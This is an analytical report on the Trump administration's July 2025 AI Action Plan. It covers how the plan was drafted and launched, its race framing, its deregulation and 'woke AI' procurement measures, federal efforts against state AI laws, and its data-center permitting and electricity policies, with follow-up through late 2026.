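# Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

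## How the plan was written and launched, and what it argues

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* is the second Trump administration's main policy statement on artificial intelligence (AI). The White House published it on July 23, 2025. The 28-page plan lists actions federal agencies should take to keep the United States ahead in AI, grouped under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. They range from tax guidance on AI training courses to export controls on parts for chipmaking machines.

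The plan filled a policy gap that Trump had created. In October 2023, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which set goals for the safe development of AI and instructed agencies to pursue them. An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot change statutes, and the next president can revoke it. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Analysts at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the stated policy in the meantime was a single sentence about sustaining American dominance.

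### Who wrote it

Trump put his science adviser, his AI and crypto "czar" and his national security adviser in charge of the plan, according to a White House statement quoted by Fox News (2025). The holders of those posts signed the plan's introduction. Michael Kratsios, who also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), signed as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, signed as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Marco Rubio, who was Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, signed under the latter post's formal title, Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs.

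Others signed the plan, but Dean Ball, a think-tank writer on AI who spent four months at OSTP, seems to have written most of it. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from shortly after he left, Ball said that OSTP got the lead role in the administration's first days and that he "personally held the pen" for most of the process. MeriTalk reported that Ball joined in mid-April, and Ball put the draft at about 75 percent of its final form by late April. He had arrived with his ideas ready, having done most of the research before he took the job. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he recalled publishing his own list of proposals within weeks of the 2024 election.

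Goldman (2025) gives a different account in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, crediting Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who came from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, with producing the plan over six months. Both accounts can be true if Sacks and Krishnan directed the work while OSTP wrote the plan. Ball's account is far more detailed, but he is describing his own work and has no first-hand knowledge of the weeks before April. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a launch-day post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he named the three signatories as the authors.

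Ball also designed the process for sharing the text with the rest of the government. Normally the White House calls in every agency with a stake in a policy and circulates full drafts. Ball sent each agency only the passages that touched its work, which he estimated led to 20 to 40 small negotiations in parallel. White House offices got the whole document about a month ahead, while agencies got it at the very end and cleared only their own items. He wanted fewer leaks, and he feared that officials with no part in an idea would block it. He also had language models play the agencies to anticipate their objections.

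The public had commented earlier through a formal request for information, which drew a little over 10,000 responses. IAPP counted 755 from organizations, and individuals sent nearly all the rest. Ball said he read many of the responses and found a small number extremely useful, including specific proposals on power for data centers. Dairy farmers also responded, and Ball wanted a section on agriculture but did not find enough ideas he was sure of.

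### What a recommended action is

Each pillar contains policy headings, each with a paragraph or two of reasoning and a bulleted list of "Recommended Policy Actions". A typical bullet starts with the name of the agency that should lead.

| Pillar | Policy headings | Recommended actions |
|---|---|---|
| I. Innovation | 15 | 58 |
| II. Infrastructure | 8 | 29 |
| III. International diplomacy and security | 7 | 16 |
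| Total | 30 | 103 |

One bullet, on evaluating AI models for national security, appears word for word under two headings, so the plan has 102 distinct actions. The mistake may have been easier to miss because the plan was cleared in pieces. The White House's press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), gives the number of actions as "over 90".

None of these actions is binding. IAPP's analysts describe the plan as advisory, without the force of law, and Ball says it has no "shalls". Some bullets are still worded like commands, such as those for agencies to "mandate" access to language models for their staff and to "require" federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. These take effect only when someone with legal authority issues the memo, rule or grant condition. The three executive orders that Trump signed the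 same day, on data-center permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in federal purchasing, do bind agencies.

The plan contains no deadlines or dollar figures. The nearest thing to a schedule is a bullet on meetings of evaluation researchers "at least twice per year". This was partly by design. Ball kept to steps that agencies could take within one to three years with their existing budgets and legal powers, which spared the administration a fight in Congress. But he knew the drawback, remarking in the Statecraft interview that the provisions of executive orders that get carried out are the ones with deadlines. The plan depends instead on softer pressure, such as the goodwill of agency heads whom Ball had visited, a launch with the president on stage and, if those fail, a call to the White House chief of staff.

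*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, examines how far that pressure has worked by auditing all 103 actions. As of August 27, 2026, it rated 7 as completed, 54 as partly implemented and 9 as in progress. It could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. The auditors call their standard strict because it requires public verification, but they explain little about how "partly implemented" differs from "in progress". "Completed" means that an agency finished a public administrative output, not that a power line was built or a worker found a job. The 33 unverified actions are not necessarily failures, since some of the work may be secret. Critics and admirers of the plan can therefore both quote the audit correctly, by citing either the 7 completed actions or the 61 that were at least partly implemented.

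### The race argument

The introduction fills two pages, but its case is complete within the first few lines:

1. The United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.
2. Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and take broad economic and military benefits.
3. So the United States and its allies must win.

The third line follows from the second only if a rival in that position would be intolerable. Sacks supplied that premise at the launch, where he called the consequences of losing "unthinkable". The pillars are meant to win the race by removing rules that slow companies down, building data centers and the power to run them, and getting allies to build on American technology.

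Three principles apply to all the pillars. AI should benefit American workers and complement their work rather than replace it. AI systems must be free from ideological bias and pursue objective truth. And the government must prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing the technology, and watch for unforeseen risks. The first principle is in tension with a later proposal for the Labor Department to fund retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

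The plan does not define winning the race, and it gives no measure of an AI ecosystem's size. In some passages leadership means having the most powerful AI systems, in others using them most inventively, and in others having the world adopt American technology as its "gold standard". Pillar III describes the United States as already ahead in data centers, computing hardware and models, and Trump told the launch audience that the country led China "very substantially". Winning must then mean staying ahead for as long as the country has rivals. No future event would settle such a race, so the case for urgency would be as strong in 2035 as in 2025.

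The AI race resembles the space race in that two large states treat a technology as a test of military strength and prestige. But the space race had a goal that anyone could check. President Kennedy called for landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the decade was out, and Apollo 11 did so in July 1969. NASA ran that effort on money from Congress, whereas the 2025 plan leaves most of the building to private companies. Washington and Moscow also both signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, while they were still rivals in space, but the plan's 103 actions include no proposal for talks with China.

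The argument depends most on the second premise, and the administration's own words give reasons to doubt it. On the page where the signatories describe America's lead, they also complain that Chinese companies have been trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. If size alone determined who sets standards, the leader would have little to fear from that. Trump unintentionally made a similar point in his speech when he warned that American firms might have to "cater to the toughest country". Such a country can write rules because it controls access to a market, whatever the size of its AI industry. A weaker premise still holds, since a large ecosystem gives a country more to export, and those who build on its chips and models tend to inherit its technical conventions. But then the influence comes from foreign adoption, and size is only one way to get it.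 Pillar III is in effect a program to increase foreign adoption. It can look less benign from abroad, and Asia Times read the plan as a vision of a world under the control of American technology.

The day before the launch, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the use of the race framing in domestic arguments. She told reporters that when people ask about jobs, air, water and children, the answer will be "But what about China?" O'Brien and Swenson (2025), in *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*, reported her remark next to one Sacks had made on his podcast, that trying to stop technology is like ordering the tides to stop and that "if we don't do it, somebody else will."

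This doesn't answer Kak, who was asking for "baseline protections" and not for a halt. Vice President JD Vance came closer at the launch when he warned that the country could "regulate ourselves to death". He could be right, but that depends on how much any given rule slows American companies, which the plan doesn't estimate. Its first recommended action is to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, so the evidence would be collected after the conclusion had been drawn.

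A better defense is that the plan included cautious measures despite its framing. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, who did not vote for Trump, called the plan broadly accelerationist and framed around beating China. He still praised its prudent investments in model evaluation, risk assessment and research into how AI systems work, and noted that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had endorsed it. This defense does not answer the criticism in Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*. The consumer group found no affirmative vision of how AI would improve ordinary Americans' lives, and wanted the American people to win the race.

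### The launch and the speech

The administration unveiled the plan at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington, at an event called "Winning the AI Race". Its hosts were the All-In podcast, which Sacks presents with three other investors, and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Goldman, who covered it for Fortune, described plush white chairs, patriotic music and videos of giant data centers. The hosts interviewed Vance, Kratsios and executives including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, whose companies are the two leading American designers of AI chips.

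Trump took the stage at 5:21 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025), and spoke for most of an hour. The transcript in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan* shows that he followed the document loosely. He listed three pillars, but his were infrastructure, exports and "getting rid of woke". He said he would sign the plan, but he signed only the three executive orders. He also said he disliked the word "artificial" and added, "We should change the name". An order of September 2026 replaced the term.

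Trump went well beyond the plan on two subjects. The first was copyright, a word that does not appear in the plan. AI companies train their models on huge numbers of books and articles, and many authors want payment. Trump said that no AI program could succeed if it had to pay for everything it read. He compared training to a person reading a book and learning from it, though he said that copying or plagiarizing an article was different. He added that China was not paying. According to IAPP's analysis, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who answered the request for information had raised copyright, and most of them feared infringement. The plan did not address their concerns, and Trump's position went against them.

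In the speech, Trump also called for a single federal standard that "supersedes all states", arguing that otherwise the most restrictive state would in effect govern the whole industry. He admitted that someone had told him beforehand this was unpopular. The plan is much more careful. It recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funds, but says Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The two differ because the plan keeps to what agencies can do alone, while a uniform national standard of the kind Trump described would need an act of Congress. A proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws had just failed in Congress, and a contributor to Tech Policy Press, commenting on the speech, observed that Congress had so far passed almost nothing on AI.

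### The charge that industry wrote it

On July 22, the day before the launch, 95 groups, including labor unions, parents' groups and privacy advocates, signed a call for a rival "People's AI Action Plan" without having seen the official plan. After the launch, Kak and her co-director, Sarah Myers West, said in a statement on the AI Now Institute's site that "Big Tech interests" had written the official plan. The news site Axios (2025) called the plan the industry's dream.

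The evidence for the charge is mostly about who was involved. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology startups, and Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which works on defense uses of AI. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) reported that Sacks's public filings class 438 of his technology investments as software or hardware companies, although the firms market themselves as AI businesses or sell AI services. It also reported that All-In, which Sacks had first wanted as host of the July event, asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. The idea worried some officials so much that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, intervened. Sacks held ethics waivers for his government work, which Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University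 in St. Louis, called a "sham" in an interview with Michigan Public (2025). Dozens of his friends in technology defended him on X after the Times story. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reported that Ball announced in June 2026 that he would join OpenAI to work on policy, but a job taken a year later is poor evidence about how the plan was drafted.

The plan's text is weaker evidence of Big Tech's influence than the guest list is. IAPP compared the plan with what organizations had asked for and found that they got much of it, including AI training for workers, investment in the grid and partnerships with business. But few of them had asked for action against "woke AI", which the plan makes a priority, and the plan also went further on export controls than their comments did. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represents hundreds of companies, praised much of the plan but complained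 to Axios that politics was "infecting" a technical discussion in the order on "woke AI". O'Brien and Swenson trace the opposition to "woke AI", and much of the wider agenda, to the podcasts of a small circle of venture capitalists who had backed Trump's campaign. "Big Tech" is probably too broad a name for those who influenced the plan, since Google's chatbot was one of that circle's favorite targets.

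Most supporters did not deny that the plan suited the industry, but argued that the industry's success is the country's. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Brent Gardner of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, said the plan put the American people's ingenuity in charge rather than bureaucrats. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, promised growth and opportunity "for everyone, everywhere". OpenAI stood to gain from the plan, so his praise is weak evidence that it would benefit the country. Sullivan's endorsement counts for more because he had been a senior official in the administration whose AI order Trump revoked.

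## Pillar I: deregulation, ideological neutrality and wider use of AI

Pillar I recommends 58 actions. The eight on deregulation and bias in AI models have drawn most of the lawsuits and objections. The rest mainly promote research and wider use of AI.

### Five ways to remove rules

The plan lists five actions under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

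In September 2025, OSTP issued its request for comments on federal rules that hinder AI. Under the plan, OSTP should then work with the agencies concerned to take "appropriate action". Such comments are better evidence of the costs of rules than of their benefits, because a company knows what it spends on compliance, but a patient whom a rule saved from a faulty diagnostic tool will probably never know.

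The plan recommends that OMB, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules, work with every agency to revise or repeal regulations, guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements that "unnecessarily" hinder AI. Agencies can often withdraw guidance quickly, but repealing a regulation usually requires a public comment period and reasons that will hold up in court. OMB had already begun, and the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) pointed to its revised policies on how agencies use and buy AI. The Wilson Center's account of the first year mentions no federal rule that an agency repealed under this action, and describes a campaign that moved quickly from federal rules to state ones.

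America's AI Action Plan recommends that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The act covers communication by wire and radio, so a state law on hiring software, for example, would rarely conflict with it.

The plan also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) investigations from the Biden years, and of all its final orders and consent decrees, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. The commission held that the original complaint had not shown a violation. It could set aside the order without a judge, who would be needed to change a court injunction, because it had issued the order itself.

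### The funding condition

Under the fifth action, federal agencies with "AI-related discretionary funding programs" should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". They must do so "consistent with applicable law". The plan says it does not aim to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it does not define "prudent".

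Read narrowly, this is ordinary grant management. If a state forbids hospitals to use diagnostic AI, a federal grant to test it there would be wasted. But the words "climate" and "may" allow a much broader reading, which the administration soon adopted.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which sets the deadlines that the plan lacked.

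| Step in the order | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Notice barring states with such laws from some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | A September notice left the question for later |
| FTC statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July |
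| FCC proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the list |
| Proposal for legislation | No date | Sent to Congress in March 2026 |

The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. About $21 billion of its $42.45 billion should be left over, partly because the administration cut construction costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Under the order, a state with an onerous AI law cannot receive BEAD's "non-deployment funds", which are for uses other than building networks.

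This goes well beyond the plan. BEAD is a broadband program, and Congress divided its money among the states by formula, so the funding is hard to describe as either AI-related or discretionary. The order also changes the test from whether a state's rules would make a particular grant less effective to whether they conflict with national AI policy. Agencies must consider a similar condition for other grants. A state with a conflicting law could meet that condition by signing a binding promise not to enforce that law while the funding lasts.

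The legal difficulty is showing that the condition relates to the purpose of the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because drinking affects road safety. Congress had also written that condition into a statute. An observer quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Want to Keep Non-Deployment Funds* thought the most interesting legal question would be how the notice explains the condition's "germaneness" to the program. The order requires the notice to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband. That will be hard to show, since a law on algorithmic hiring, for example, does not prevent companies from laying fiber. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats objected in *E&C Democrats Press NTIA Administrator on BEAD Funding Updates* (2026) that an executive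 order cannot override the broadband statute, and warned of years of litigation.

So far there has been little to litigate. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, had promised guidance by the end of the summer, but its September 3 notice dealt only with a new round of construction bids. The next day, Neenan (2026) published *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that on September 30 six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, urged the administration to release the guidance. The AI condition may not be the cause of the delay, since NTIA's stated reason was to keep everyone focused on construction, and states with no AI laws were waiting alongside those with many.

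### Lawsuits and preemption

The Attorney General's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created a Department of Justice task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. In two prominent cases, the department has backed suits that Elon Musk's company xAI had already filed.

One was xAI's suit against Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order singles out. The law prohibits "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI-assisted decisions, in hiring or lending for example, that disfavor people by race, sex or other protected traits. The department moved to join the suit in April 2026. It argued in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* that the law violates equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.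 Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out that the complaint does not mention effects on interstate commerce, although the order's main objection was the burden of fifty different regimes.

By July, Colorado had either repealed the disputed law, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, or revised it, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025, before the order was issued.

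The Minnesota case has gone worse for xAI. The state banned "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. In August, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, 2026, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed the same day. The case was an odd choice for the administration because the plan itself names malicious deepfakes as a risk and praises a federal law against sexual ones.

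The FTC (2026) argues that the federal ban on deceptive business practices can preempt, or displace, state AI laws. It reasons that if users expect accurate answers and a state makes a company alter them, the company deceives its users by obeying the state, so the state law must give way. The FTC used Colorado's law as its example and took comments until July 31. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The FTC's argument is also weaker if a company openly tells users how it adjusts its model's answers, because the company is then probably not deceiving them and could obey both laws.

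An act of Congress would be a firmer basis for preemption. In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, sent to Congress in March 2026, the administration asked for a national standard that would override some state AI laws. States would keep their powers over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government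 block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by late autumn. Both suggest that Congress would require federal regulation in exchange for preemption, whereas the Action Plan aims to "remove red tape".

At the launch, Trump argued against having fifty different sets of state AI rules. His argument is strongest for small companies, since a startup can't afford lawyers in every state. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, though most bills never become law. Trump's argument supports a national standard, but it doesn't justify weakening state laws before there is one, which is the order's purpose.

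State legislators have made the federalism objection. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* cites a statement by their national conference titled "Partnership, Not Preemption". Many Republicans share the objection, as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws showed in July 2025. The safety objection is that three years is a very long time in AI to bar state laws about model development. The bar would probably cover laws passed by California and New York that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the House draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

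### Who decides what is neutral

The plan also aims to keep ideology out of AI. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to delete references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. These edits can change what a state court counts as careful conduct, because Colorado's original law and a 2025 Texas law both gave legal protection to companies that followed NIST's guidance. The Wilson Center's account of the plan's first year mentions no revised edition of the framework.

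The action with more commercial force tells the government to contract only with developers of frontier language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", put this into effect on the day of the launch. It narrowed the rule from developers to the models that agencies buy, and set two principles:

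- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

OMB's December 2025 guidance requires vendors to give agencies an acceptable-use policy, documents summarizing how the model works and where it fails, instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the standing instructions that steer a model's answers or the results of bias tests. New contracts must include the principles, and a vendor that breaks them and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and be charged for removing its model.

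The obvious objection is that the government can't define neutrality without taking a side, and the order's wording gives critics evidence for this. The only ideological dogma it names is DEI, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model biased. Scholars disagree about both concepts, so a rule that treats them as dogma takes a side in that debate.

Defenders reply that the government is only choosing what to buy, as any employer can when it refuses a tool that lectures its staff. The order also expresses reluctance to regulate models in the private market. It cites real failures, including an image generator that changed the race of popes and America's founders. People can recognize such errors without a theory of neutrality because the race of a figure like George Washington is a historical fact.

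The reply works for cases like that, and for copies of a model that only civil servants use. It works less well when a company sells the same model to everyone, because changing the model to keep a federal contract also changes it for the public. The paperwork is light, so the larger risk is probably that companies will avoid anything that might annoy an official. The reply also can't be used to defend the FTC's proposed statement, because the FTC isn't buying anything. The statement would apply a similar idea of accuracy to the whole market, and EFF argued that this would make the commission an "arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate", in violation of the First Amendment.

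### Open models and research computing

The plan supports open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Startups can adapt them freely, organizations can use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and researchers can study them properly. The plan also sees "geostrategic value" in American open models becoming a global standard. But it leaves the decision to release a model to the developer, and its actions on open models mostly concern access to computing power. The industry is divided. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly called open models inherently unsafe, while Nvidia has led an alliance of companies that supports them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

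The most original proposal was a financial market for computing. Startups and academics often can't get large amounts of computing without signing long contracts with the biggest cloud companies. In a spot market they could buy a week of capacity at the day's price, and in a forward market they could fix a price now for capacity next year. The Wilson Center found that the federal government had created neither. In August 2026 Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on platforms that would treat computing as an asset for investors. The platforms could pay for more data centers, but they don't give a university lab a way to rent capacity for a week. Spot and forward markets may be hard to create partly because computing is less uniform than oil or wheat, since an hour on one cluster can be worth much more than an hour on another.

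Giving researchers resources directly has worked better. The National AI Research Resource, a program that provides computing, models and data from agencies and companies, has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

For science more broadly, the plan recommends automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely. The National Science Foundation has announced a $400 million network of these laboratories, with $380 million of its own money, which makes this one of the better-funded parts of the pillar. The plan also recommends incentives to publish data and suggests exploring a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands.

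### Government, the military and workers

According to the plan, slow adoption limits AI's benefits more than any lack of good models does. The plan proposes a "try-first" culture for companies, with trials supervised by regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. It goes further for civil servants, saying that every employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model should have access to one "to the maximum extent practicable".

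The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, now lets agencies choose AI tools through shared purchasing systems and agreements negotiated for the whole government. The Wilson Center calls this one of the pillar's clearest results. It is less clear whether agencies choose well. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration itself, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Small startups also still struggle to sell to the government.

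The plan's proposals for the military are more ambitious. It recommends that the Defense Department list tasks to automate, arrange priority access to private computing resources in a national emergency, and build a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems. Once the department has successfully automated a task, it should switch to the AI version permanently.

That instruction is hard to reconcile with the principle that AI should complement workers, and so is the proposal to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. Under the plan, the Labor Department would also help states identify these workers and let states use emergency funds for people likely to lose their jobs next. Another action sets up a research hub to plan for a range of possible effects on jobs. These are sensible precautions if AI will replace some people, as the plan evidently assumes. The principle is easier to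 defend as a hope that new jobs across the economy will make up for lost ones. But employers decide which jobs to cut, and the plan gives them little reason to keep people. The closest thing to an incentive is Treasury guidance that would let employers reimburse AI training tax-free.

The Labor Department has since published an AI literacy framework, opened an apprenticeship portal and announced about $50 million in reskilling grants, which would retrain about 10,000 people at $5,000 each.

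## Pillar II: data centers, electricity and chips

Pillar II covers AI data centers, the electricity to run them and the chips inside them. America's AI Action Plan, in the copy in AGORA, says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China's has grown rapidly.

The claim about China is right. China had close to 3,900 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, about three times as much as the United States, but it generates only a little over twice as much electricity. The claim about America is wrong if "capacity" means power plants, because the country has more than twice the generating capacity it had in 1980. Demand stagnated instead, with Americans using hardly more electricity in 2020 than in 2005, so utilities had little reason to build.

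The plan mostly blames permits for slow construction, arguing that environmental rules make it "almost impossible" to build fast enough. Trump made the same case in December 2026, when he contrasted China's 11 new nuclear plants in four years with America's one, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026). Permits do slow projects down, but they don't explain why plants weren't built when demand was flat and nobody needed them. They matter more now that demand is growing again.

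### One data center, four permitting tools

Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on the day of the launch. The order covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. It also covers the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that support them, for example when a sponsor commits at least $500 million. A 300-megawatt data center for training AI models would qualify for help, for instance, if a company planned to build it on farmland and had to fill several acres of wetland.

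The first tool is a categorical exclusion under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major actions, such as issuing a permit, and a full study can take years. An exclusion lets an agency skip the study for a type of action that normally has no significant effect. The order gave agencies ten days to list the exclusions they already had. It also set a presumption that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a review. An exclusion could apply even to a 300-megawatt industrial site, because the agency may be approving only a small part of it, such as a road across a stream. Some states, including California and New York, have their own environmental review laws, which a federal exclusion doesn't change.

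FAST-41, named after a section of a 2015 transport law, coordinates the timetable for a project's federal permits. The federal Permitting Council publishes a target date for each permit, and a lead agency keeps the other agencies on schedule. This shortens the wait between permits without relaxing their requirements. The council's director, Emily Domenech, said that working in parallel cut the time per project by 25 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process*. The Wilson Center says the data centers covered so far do not yet provide enough evidence that permitting times are shorter.

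The wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act. A nationwide permit approves a class of projects in advance, so developers don't have to apply individually. The plan suggested one large enough to cover a modern AI data center, and developers wouldn't have to notify the Corps before building. The order only told the Army to review whether such a permit was needed. The Corps' 2026 permits mention data centers, but only for small wetland fills, according to the anonymous Compute Law Blog. The imagined company has several acres to fill, so it would probably still have to apply individually. Many real data centers need no such permit. Willson (2026) reported in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that they have moved faster because a court ruling, unrelated to the plan, shrank the scope of the Clean Water Act.

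The company could also give up the farmland and lease a federal site. The order directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer suitable land and allows the Defense Department to lease space on military bases. Such a site may already have roads and old transmission lines, and may be exempt from local zoning. But a federal lease is a federal action, so it can trigger a NEPA review that the company would have avoided on private land.

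None of these measures connects the data center to the grid. Where capacity is short, waits for a new connection commonly run from four to seven years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research cited by Gibbs (2026) in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*. Saving a year on a federal permit does little for a company that waits five years for power. The company could build its own gas plant, but it would usually need an air permit from the state, and the county could still refuse zoning approval.

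### The first projects

On April 2, 2026, the Permitting Council (2026) gave a data center FAST-41 coverage for the first time. The project expands a campus near Richmond, Virginia, where QTS already runs four buildings. Federal permitting should finish in June 2027, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *QTS Richmond Campus 5 (RIC 5) Data Center 5 (DC5)* (2026), and QTS expects to start construction by January 2028.

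The second project is far larger, a 10-gigawatt data center complex that SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, plans to build at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) says it will be the largest AI data center in the world. In September the Army Corps got more time for its environmental assessment and wetland permit. Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) now estimates that the permits will be complete on January 29, 2027, less than eight months after the project was posted. That would be fast, but the posting describes only two data center buildings, on private land next to the federal site. The campus also needs a transmission line of roughly 50 miles, which Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports is still going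 through route selection and regulatory review.

The Energy Department had listed the Ohio plant among 16 possible federal sites in April 2025, before the plan came out. It then chose four others for a first round: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. At Savannah River, the government has picked a contractor, Amentum, to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power plant, but the lease is not final yet.

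Congress has since gone further than the plan could. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which shortens the time for environmental lawsuits, limits who can bring them and makes it harder for courts to stop construction. The law also expands federal authority over large transmission lines and protects existing permits, according to Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*. Renewable energy groups wanted that protection because they feared the administration would cancel their projects. Critics say the law weakens environmental safeguards and the role of Native American tribes in historic preservation reviews. The plan probably deserves little credit for the law, since businesses had lobbied for one for years.

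### Finding the electricity

The plan's grid policy starts with existing power plants. It would prevent "premature" closures and draw on backup generators when demand peaks. The Energy Department was already preventing closures. In May 2025, days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, it ordered the plant to keep running. Existing plants are the quickest source of power, but owners often close plants because they cost too much to run, and customers end up paying if the government keeps them open.

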